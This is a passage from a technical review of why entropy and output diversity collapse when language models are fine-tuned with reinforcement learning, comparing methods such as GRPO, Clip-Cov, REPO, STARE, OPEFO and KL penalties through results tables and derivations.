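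Holding entropy steady does not necessarily make a model more accurate. In these trials, the bonus of 0.005 and the KL penalty both kept entropy steady, but neither improved accuracy. The KL penalty lowered accuracy, perhaps because it penalizes every change from the reference model, including changes that remove errors.

### Covariance or the sign of the advantage?

Jin and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for entropy collapse, that tokens with positive advantages cause it. To test this, they compared Clip-Cov with a method that zeroes the gradients of the same share of tokens but picks them at random from those with positive advantages. They also trained on tokens of one sign only. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, with four updates per batch except in the second row:

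| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | At least one of 64 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random clipping, positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

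Clip-Cov preserved much more entropy than random clipping, so it matters which tokens a method removes. It is odd that random clipping had any effect. If it removed the usual 0.02% of tokens, it would hardly change the average update. The table has one value per method, so the difference between 0.018 and 0.058 may be ordinary variation between runs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covariance, though, because random clipping acts on right responses and Clip-Cov acts mostly on wrong ones. A closer control would remove random tokens with negative advantages. Another would remove rare tokens from wrong responses without computing a covariance, to test whether covariance adds anything beyond rarity.

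Training only on advantages of one sign had a much larger effect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, final entropy was 2.18 nats with non-positive advantages and 0.028 nats with non-negative ones. Hao and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

With fresh samples, training on only the right or only the wrong responses just rescales the expected gradient for each prompt, in a neural network as well as in a tabular policy, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the sign is what counts. The factor is $1-p$ with right responses only and $p$ with wrong responses only, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. Across many prompts, training on right responses therefore gives more weight to hard prompts, and training on wrong responses gives more weight to easy ones. The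 covariance is higher on easy prompts, so this weighting should make entropy fall faster with wrong responses only, which is the opposite of the result.

Clipping could produce the observed difference. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch in all their single-sign runs, so clipping was active. When the model trains only on right responses, the upper limit blocks many updates that would raise entropy. Rare tokens also reach the lower limit sooner than likely ones, so when the model trains only on wrong responses, that limit blocks many updates that would reduce entropy.

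Other runs support this explanation. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.539. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount reduced entropy to 0.016, and tightening it to 0.12 raised entropy to 0.047. Hao and colleagues counted clipped tokens early in training and found that most had low probability. Repeating the single-sign runs with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, would show how much of the difference clipping explains.

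Jin and colleagues also used the sign of the advantage to control entropy. Their method gives positive-advantage tokens a weight between 0 and 1, which it raises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 nats and lowers by 0.05 when entropy is below that. Final entropy was 0.187 on Qwen and 0.195 on Llama, so the sign clearly works as a control, even if it does not explain the collapse.

Some researchers give larger advantages to tokens from high-entropy contexts, hoping to encourage exploration. Under the covariance account, this amplifies entropy changes in both directions, so it should speed up a decline that has already begun. Hao and colleagues observed faster collapse with two such methods, as predicted. Jin and colleagues also found that one of these methods ended with slightly less entropy than GRPO.

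### Subtracting log-probability from the advantage

Petrenko and colleagues change the advantage of every token instead of selecting a few. Their method, REPO (regulated entropy policy optimization), replaces $A$ with

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a)=A(a)-\beta L(a),\qquad L(a)=\log\pi_a-\mathbb{E}\log\pi.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Likely tokens lose advantage and rare tokens gain it.

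To see why this must raise entropy to first order, write $u(a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_a$. The gradient of entropy is $-\mathbb{E}[L\,u]$, so the extra term in REPO's update is exactly $\beta\nabla H$. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy becomes

$$\Delta H_{\text{REPO}}\approx\Delta H+\eta\beta\,\|\nabla H\|^2.$$

The added term is never negative when $\beta>0$. The proof makes no tabular assumption, so it also covers networks with shared weights.

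In the three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the squared length of the entropy gradient is 0.082. Ordinary training reduces entropy by $0.057\eta$ nats per step, so an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta\approx0.69$ cancels the decline. The bonus changes the advantages from 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7 to about 0.03, 1.27 and −0.49. Expected reward still rises, but by $0.038\eta$ instead of $0.077\eta$, and the gap between the logits of the two right answers narrows instead of widening.

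REPO is therefore an entropy bonus in another form, as Petrenko and colleagues show. In practice, an exact bonus requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, but REPO can estimate its correction from the sampled token alone. REPO also reduces noise when advantage and log-probability are positively correlated, because the correction then cancels part of the variation in the advantage.

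The correction changes during training to avoid the tuning problems of a fixed bonus. It doubles when entropy is below its initial level and halves when entropy is above that level. If the correction becomes very small, its sign flips so that it can also push entropy down.

Most of their experiments use a variant, REPO-R, in which $\beta$ is proportional to the size of the token's advantage. It gives more weight to rare tokens in correct responses and reduces the penalty for rare tokens in incorrect ones. Strictly, the first-order guarantee doesn't cover this variant, because $\beta$ differs between actions in the same context. REPO-R also has no effect when every response in a group earns the same reward, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus would still have one.

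REPO-R held entropy steady and was more accurate than GRPO on both AppWorld and contest mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues also controlled entropy by adjusting the upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32, and this method improved on DAPO. But their best AppWorld result came from RLOO, which makes one update per batch and has no explicit entropy control. With Qwen-3-32B and the numerical fixes, RLOO scored 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one.

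In the sequential training on mathematics and AppWorld, DAPO and REPO-R did better than GRPO on the second task, and the REPO-R models began the second stage with ample entropy. However, each model appears to have been trained with the same method in both stages, so the advantage could come from the second-stage training as well as from the entropy left after the first. Training all the first-stage models with a single method in the second stage would separate the two effects.

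### Reweighting by predicted entropy change

STARE, the method of Luo and colleagues, is based on the near-criticality result that a slight reweighting should be enough to reverse the fall in entropy. While average entropy is below a target of 0.3 nats, STARE takes the 10% of tokens in correct responses with the highest surprisal and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. Above the target, training reverts to GRPO.

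They tested the prediction by leaving the weight on throughout training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a weight of 1.01 slowed the entropy decline, weights of 1.05 and above made entropy grow, and weights of 2 or more made training diverge. With the target switched on, any weight between 1.05 and 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3.

An even more useful test covers all four combinations of likely or rare tokens with positive or negative advantages. Luo and colleagues changed one combination at a time, strengthening its updates if they should raise entropy and weakening them if they should lower it. All four changes slowed the entropy collapse. These runs made one update per batch, so clipping cannot explain the result, although it might explain the results of the single-sign experiments.

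STARE also restored entropy after it had fallen. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, entropy fell below 0.2 nats by step 5,000 under GRPO, but under STARE it began to recover at around step 3,500 and returned to the target range.

On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, has no entropy target. At each step it estimates how much every token's update will change entropy. Let $I$ be the total predicted increase and $D$ the size of the total predicted decrease. OPEFO multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the others by $1-\lambda$, with

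$$\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I}.$$

The weighted totals then cancel. If $D=0.51$ and $I=0.49$, for example, $\lambda$ is 0.02 and both totals become about 0.50.

The OPEFO experiment comes closest to a direct test of the first-order theory. STARE and REPO measure entropy and correct it when it drifts, so they would stabilize it even if the theory were wrong about why it originally declined. OPEFO responds only to the predicted change in entropy, yet entropy stayed smooth and stable, while it collapsed under GRPO with one update per batch. OPEFO's estimate of the change is approximate, but it was evidently accurate enough to prevent a large drift.

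The average $\lambda$ during training was 0.001, so the opposing flows were nearly equal. This is consistent with near-criticality and hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of a severe imbalance, at least after the first steps.

### Gains in accuracy

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
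|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| Upper clipping limit 0.28 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 51.9 |

(For Qwen3-4B-Base, the published averages of 48.9 for Clip-Cov and 49.2 for KL-Cov do not match the six scores, so the table gives recalculated values.)

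Making one update per batch instead of eight, with a higher learning rate, raised accuracy by about five points even though entropy still collapsed. OPEFO added about two more points. On the first model, Clip-Cov scored five points higher than ordinary GRPO but less than one point higher than GRPO with one update. Cui and colleagues compared their methods only with GRPO runs that made eight updates per batch, so their gains might also have been smaller against a stronger baseline.

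OPEFO's ablation table repeats the scores from eight updates in its row for GRPO with one update, which makes every variant look better by comparison. The correct score for that row is 50.1. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.001 scored 49.8, adjusting only the entropy-raising updates scored 50.8, and adjusting only the others scored 50.3.

The baseline has a similar effect with Llama. In Jin and colleagues' runs, controlling entropy through the weight on positive advantages raised average accuracy from 21.4% to 21.6%. Using one update per batch instead of four raised it to 26.0%.

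Higher entropy also does not reliably help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts. In the runs of Jin and colleagues, Clip-Cov raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 71.3% to 75.8%. But on AIME 2024, Xu and colleagues measured 64.7% for Clip-Cov, 65.6% for ordinary GRPO and 54.9% for the entropy bonus. The contest has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On Llama, the model with 2.18 nats of entropy solved 57.0% of problems at least once, compared with 58.8% for the one with 0.028 nats.

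STARE has the most consistent gains. Luo and colleagues compared it with their own GRPO runs, which already made one update per batch, in six settings with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 3.4 to 5.9 points higher with STARE. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts was also higher throughout training, so the preserved entropy was not just variation in wording.

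The paper's comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence, because Luo and colleagues copied most of those scores from earlier publications. STEER, a method from Hao and colleagues that down-weights tokens with large predicted entropy changes, averages 49.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO baseline that Luo and colleagues trained themselves has the same average, and the copied score for KL-Cov is 2.7 points lower.

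The length of training may explain some of the disagreement, because preserving entropy may help only in long runs. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO's accuracy on AIME peaked after about 1,000 steps, while STARE's was still rising as training approached 5,000 steps.

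## How a trained policy ends up more concentrated than the tilted optimum

To tell whether ordinary training removes more variety than its objective requires, we should compare the trained policy with the tilted optimum, which keeps equally good answers in the ratio they had under the reference policy. We can't tell this from methods that keep entropy high. With exact gradients and unlimited time, a tabular policy trained with a KL penalty reaches the tilted optimum, but it can become much narrower than the optimum along the way and widen again only slowly.

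### The policy gradient with a KL penalty

Let $\ell_a=\log(\pi_a/\pi_{\text{ref},a})$ be the log-ratio of an action's probability to its reference probability, and let $\bar\ell=\sum_b\pi_b\ell_b$ be the average under the policy. The penalty lowers the reward of action $a$ by $\beta\ell_a$, so the expected update for a tabular softmax policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi_a\big[A_a-\beta(\ell_a-\bar\ell)\big].$$

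At the tilted optimum, $r_a-\beta\ell_a$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every action. The bracket is this quantity minus its average, so it is zero for every action and the update stops. No other policy that gives every action some probability has this property.

Gradient ascent also converges to the tilted optimum. Adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus, so the convergence theorem for entropy bonuses applies. The covariance mechanism therefore can't leave a policy permanently more concentrated than this optimum, but convergence can be slow if any action becomes rare along the way.

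*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, deriving fast convergence from the strong concavity that a KL penalty gives the objective. The objective is strongly concave in the probabilities, but training adjusts logits or network weights. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that gradient training need not find an equilibrium that exists among policies.

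### Overshoot and slow return

Take two equally good answers, and let $d$ be the log of their ratio minus its value under the reference. At the start of training $d=0$ and the penalty has no effect. The reward term then widens the ratio, as it does without a penalty, and only the growing gap brings the penalty into play. Once the wrong answers are gone, every advantage is zero and the penalty acts alone. Substituting into the update gives, for small steps,

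$$\Delta d=-2\eta\beta\,\pi_1\pi_2\,d.$$

The return is slow because the rarer answer's probability multiplies the rate. In the three-answer example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first two answers are right. After about 90 steps with $\eta=1$, the unpenalized policy gives those two answers probabilities of 0.977 and 0.023, a ratio of 43:1. From there, shrinking the log-ratio error by a factor of $e$ would take about 2,200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, or 22,000 at $\beta=0.001$.

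The full path is somewhat worse than this suggests, because a few wrong answers remain and keep widening the gap between the two right ones. The following figures come from integrating the update numerically with exact gradients and $\beta=0.01$. They are illustrative, and the step counts don't predict how many steps a language model would need.

| Steps (η = 1) | Expected reward | Answer 1 : answer 2 | Entropy (nats) |
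|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 6 : 1 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 99.4% | 39 : 1 | 0.15 |
| 860 | 99.93% | 74 : 1 | 0.08 |
| 2,200 | 99.96% | 51 : 1 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 99.97% | 31 : 1 | 0.14 |
| 4,200 | 99.97% | 12 : 1 | 0.28 |
| Tilted optimum | 100% | 6 : 1 | 0.41 |

The policy is most concentrated around step 860, long after accuracy has stopped improving visibly. Stopping the run anywhere between steps 90 and 3,000 would give a policy with at most about a third of the optimum's entropy.

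The ratio can move away from its target while the objective improves at every step. The KL divergence from the policy to the tilted optimum falls throughout, from 29.6 nats at the start to 0.66 at step 90 and 0.17 at step 860. Nearly all of the initial divergence comes from wrong answers, since at $\beta=0.01$ each percentage point of errors adds about one nat. Gradient ascent removes these errors quickly and worsens the split in the process, but the distorted split adds only 0.11 nats at step 860.

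The extra factor $\pi_a$ causes both the overshoot and the delay. Under the natural gradient, the same penalty gives $\Delta d=-\eta\beta d$. The ratio starts at its target and stays there. If something else disturbed it, the error would shrink by a factor of $e$ every 100 steps, however rare the second answer had become.

GRPO's standardization should make the overshoot larger. As accuracy rises, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation strengthens the reward term relative to the penalty, by a factor of about 13 at 99.4% accuracy. Equally good answers still have equal advantages, so the policy would eventually return to the 6:1 split, but it would start from further away.

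### Which divergence the penalty uses

Some researchers blame this concentration on the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, heavily penalizes a policy for giving very low probability to outputs the reference produces.

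With right-or-wrong rewards, the two directions agree about how the optimum divides probability among right answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that both optima keep the reference's split among right answers and also its split among wrong ones. They differ in total accuracy. If the reference is right with probability $q$, the reverse-KL optimum is right with probability

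$$Z^*=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac1\beta\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For $q=0.7$ and $\beta=0.01$ this is 1 to more than 40 decimal places. The forward-KL optimum is right 99.7% of the time.

So any difference in variety among right answers must arise during training. The forward penalty changes each logit by

$$\eta\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref},a}-\pi_a),$$

which has no factor of $\pi_a$ in front. Suppose answer 2 has fallen to a probability of 0.001 and the wrong answer has disappeared. At $\beta=0.01$, the forward penalty raises its logit by about $0.001\eta$ per step and the reverse penalty by only about $0.00005\eta$. The forward penalty still pulls when the answer has almost vanished.

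Some GRPO code may already behave this way by accident. A common estimator of the reverse KL, known as k3, averages $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over samples. It estimates the penalty correctly, but if the code differentiates this expression while treating the samples as fixed, the expected gradient is that of the forward KL. The estimator can act on a rare answer only when that answer is sampled, so the pull would be correct on average but very noisy.

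Reusing samples introduces another mismatch. According to a summary of *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), estimators like k3 often lack the importance weights needed when an older policy generated the samples, so the gradient does not match the intended objective. Training may then settle somewhere other than that objective's tilted optimum.

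### Measuring the distance to the optimum

Measuring the gap for a real model requires samples from its tilted optimum. For right-or-wrong rewards and small $\beta$, these are easy to get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding the wrong responses. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, ten samples yield about one from the optimum. With graded rewards, one can weight each reference sample by $e^{r/\beta}$ and resample, but at small $\beta$ a few samples get almost all the weight. Sequential Monte Carlo methods reduce this problem by resampling in stages while the responses are still being generated.

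Dymetman's toy model, which ended with far less entropy than the restricted reference, is a small example of such a gap. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* gives a larger one. Its simulated task has 48 types of problem and 200 actions, 12 of which are right for each type. The reference gives the right actions about 10% of the probability in total. A small neural network started from this reference and was trained for 1,000 steps under several penalties, with the expected reward and the penalty calculated exactly.

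The measured quantity is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+\,\|\,\pi^+)$, where the plus sign means "among right answers only". It is zero at the forward-KL and reverse-KL optima, but the trained networks did not reach zero. Among runs with about 96% accuracy, those with ordinary penalties had a substantially larger divergence and found fewer of the right actions in 64 samples than those with CoKL, the paper's own method. CoKL penalizes exactly this divergence, so it had an advantage on that measure, though less obviously on the number of right actions found.

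This is good evidence that optimization can fail to reach the target even without sampling noise in the actions. It does not isolate the effect of the factor $\pi_a$, because the network shares its weights across problems and was trained with Adam, which changes how fast the probabilities of common and rare actions move relative to each other.

The same paper's language-model runs include a case where the ideal policy is known without any resampling. Qwen3 models trained on mathematics and then on chat, with a penalty on 512 of the mathematics prompts during the second stage. Those prompts earned no reward in that stage. The best policy on them is therefore the starting model itself, whatever the coefficient. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems:

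| Model | Before chat training | No penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 |

The reverse KL penalty left the largest model far worse at mathematics than no penalty did. The objective cannot explain this, so something in the estimation or optimization failed. The runs are a poor comparison of the two KL directions, because the coefficients were very different (0.001 for the reverse KL and 1 for the forward KL) and both came from a search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The test problems were also not among the 512 penalized prompts, and accuracy does not measure concentration. The runs show that a penalized model can end up far from its ideal policy, but not whether it ends up more or less concentrated.

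Outside language models, *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) compares fine-tuned generative networks with exact reweighting of the original distribution. Under reweighting, the coefficient at which coverage falls to half should be 1.24 times as large for the forward KL as for the reverse KL. In the trained networks, the forward-KL coefficient was far smaller than the reverse-KL one in one dimension, about equal in two and slightly larger in three, so the target distribution alone did not reliably predict what training produced.

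How close must training come before its diversity is guaranteed? Skobelev and colleagues measure concentration by collision probability, the chance $C$ that two independent samples coincide. They prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, and their proof works for either direction of the divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the identity that the shortfall in the penalized objective is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Putting the two together gives

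$$|C(\pi)-C(\pi^*)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=0.001$, a policy's collision probability is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the optimum's only if its shortfall is at most 0.00001, the value of one right answer in 100,000. A policy with a larger shortfall may still be that close. But reward curves from language-model runs can't resolve a difference of 0.00001, so a flat curve is not evidence that the split between right answers has converged.

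### The share due to the objective

In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective causes diversity collapse regardless of the optimization algorithm, because the tilted optimum itself has low diversity. They rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions, and report more varied outputs from language models and chemical models with both forward and reverse KL.

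The theory and the remedy are both sound, but "regardless of the algorithm" applies to only part of the entropy loss. In the three-answer example, every algorithm that reaches the optimum ends at 6:1, but the ordinary gradient spends thousands of steps well beyond that ratio. A KL-regularized objective also doesn't need to have a narrow optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a two-mode example in which the reward is the log-ratio between a desired mixture and the reference, so the tilted optimum is exactly the desired mixture, with both modes intact.

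Skobelev and colleagues separate the two contributions with a simple identity. For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and a distribution $p$ that one would like it to resemble,

$$\mathbb{E}\,C(\hat\pi)-C(p)=\big(\mathbb{E}\,C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\big)+\big(C(\pi^*)-C(p)\big).$$

The first bracket contains all the error from estimation, approximation and optimization, and the second contains the part due to the objective itself. They present this split as bookkeeping and do not estimate either bracket for any model trained by reinforcement learning.

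For the three-answer policy at step 860, with the reference as $p$, the collision probability is 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the tilted optimum and 0.46 for the reference. The objective accounts for 0.30 of the 0.51 increase over the reference, and the overshoot accounts for 0.22 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Most of this increase is the intended result of removing a wrong answer. The proportions would change with a different $p$, and they depend heavily on when training stops.

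Their experiments address one component of the first bracket, the possibility that a network cannot represent a more varied distribution. They compared four instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before any further training, three of the four had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio to the human level was within 10% of 1 for all four models on every survey. The networks could therefore represent human-like variety on these multiple-choice questions. It is less certain that they can do so for long solutions, although fine-tuning on human programs also moved the models' structural variety towards the human level, whether it started above or below that level.

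During the overshoot, the reward and KL terms pull the ratio in opposite directions, but for equally good answers every positive KL coefficient leads back to the same split. The view in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the KL term merely opposes a pressure from reward maximization therefore describes the path of the ordinary gradient better than its end point.

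The paper's preferred method combines the KL term with inverse probability scaling, maximizing the average of $r/\pi$ minus the penalty. Taken literally, the average of $r/\pi$ is the same for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability, because dividing by $\pi$ cancels the probability in the average. The scaled reward affects training only because the update treats the denominator as a constant. The method favours an even split between right answers, so it sets a broader target than the tilted optimum rather than helping the policy reach that optimum.

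### Variance accumulation

Sampling noise can lower entropy even when the expected update is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this variance accumulation. Its simplest example is iterative self-distillation, in which a model trains on all of its own responses as if each had earned a reward of 1. With no baseline, each sample changes the parameters, but these updates average to zero.

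If entropy is concave along the possible updates, a random move costs more entropy in one direction than the opposite move gains. Huang and colleagues show that the expected loss per step is at least

$$\frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}F,$$

where $m$ is the number of samples, $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature and $\operatorname{Tr}F$ is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The loss is proportional to $\eta^2$, whereas the covariance effect is proportional to $\eta$, so smaller steps would reduce this loss even in a proportionally longer run.

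The concavity condition matters more than the paper allows. In a tabular policy with two answers, entropy is concave in the difference between the logits only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. At 50% each, a step with $\eta=0.1$ and one sample lowers expected entropy by about 0.00125 nats. At 97%, the same noise raises it slightly. So the theorem explains how noise starts a concentration, and it does not by itself show that expected entropy falls at every later step. (A network with shared weights may have its threshold elsewhere.)

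Huang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with grade-school mathematics problems, plain gradient steps and no KL penalty. Entropy rose on some steps and fell on others, but declined over the run. They then gave every response a reward of −1, which penalizes likely responses most often and might be expected to raise entropy. Entropy usually rose from one step to the next, but occasional large drops outweighed the rises. Zero-mean noise readily explains this net decline, which is hard to explain by the familiar account that training reinforces common responses.

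The two runs each used only one random seed, and the model's weights were in bfloat16, whose rounding might itself cause drift. Repeating the runs at several learning rates and in higher precision would take little compute.

The evidence for reinforcement learning itself is indirect. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without advantage estimation, which reduces noise. The models trained with it lost less entropy and reached a similar final training reward. However, the experiment may have changed more than the noise. Subtracting a baseline would change only the noise, but methods such as GRPO also rescale the advantages, and the runs on SmolLM2-360M, the smaller model, used AdamW, whose step sizes depend on the noise.

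A KL penalty should limit the excess concentration. At the tilted optimum, $r-\beta\ell$ is the same for every response, so if training includes the penalty in the reward and subtracts the average, every sampled update is exactly zero. Noise can therefore push a penalized policy off course only before it reaches the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for on-policy distillation, where a student model trains on its own samples to match a teacher. The gradient noise vanishes once the student matches the teacher.

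They also suggest a better way of looking at entropy. If a model is right with probability $\rho$, its response entropy is

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^++(1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies among right and wrong responses and $h(\rho)\le\log2$ is the entropy of being right or wrong. In their runs, $H^-$ was usually several times as large as $H^+$. Suppose the values are 60 and 20 nats. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers the total from about 48 to 28 nats without removing a single right solution. For small $\beta$, the tilted optimum on a given prompt has the reference's $H^+$, so a decline in $H^+$ for that prompt is a direct sign of overshoot, and a decline in $H$ is not.

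The proposed remedy, conditional KL, acts only on this part. It takes the log-ratio to the reference for each right response in a group, subtracts the group's average over right responses, and penalizes what remains. Wrong responses carry no penalty, so the coefficient can be large without limiting accuracy. With $\beta=1$ in the three-answer example, an ordinary KL penalty would limit accuracy to 86%, while a conditional penalty would allow 100%. At the same $\beta$, the conditional penalty would also shrink the log-ratio error at a 43:1 split by a factor of $e$ in about 22 steps.

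When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO on the MATH dataset for up to 20 epochs, a conditional penalty of 1 preserved the distribution over right responses about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3 and gave consistently higher accuracy. It did not preserve the distribution completely, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters.

### Other causes of the gap

Several features of real training could also leave a model narrower than its tilted optimum, or make it appear so. Clipping can lower entropy, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge it as a competing explanation. Adam could instead shrink the overshoot in a tabular policy, but its effect in a network is unknown. Reusing samples without the right importance weights changes where the reward and the penalty balance. A sharp reward model can narrow the tilted optimum itself, and a policy that matches that optimum is narrow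 without having overshot.
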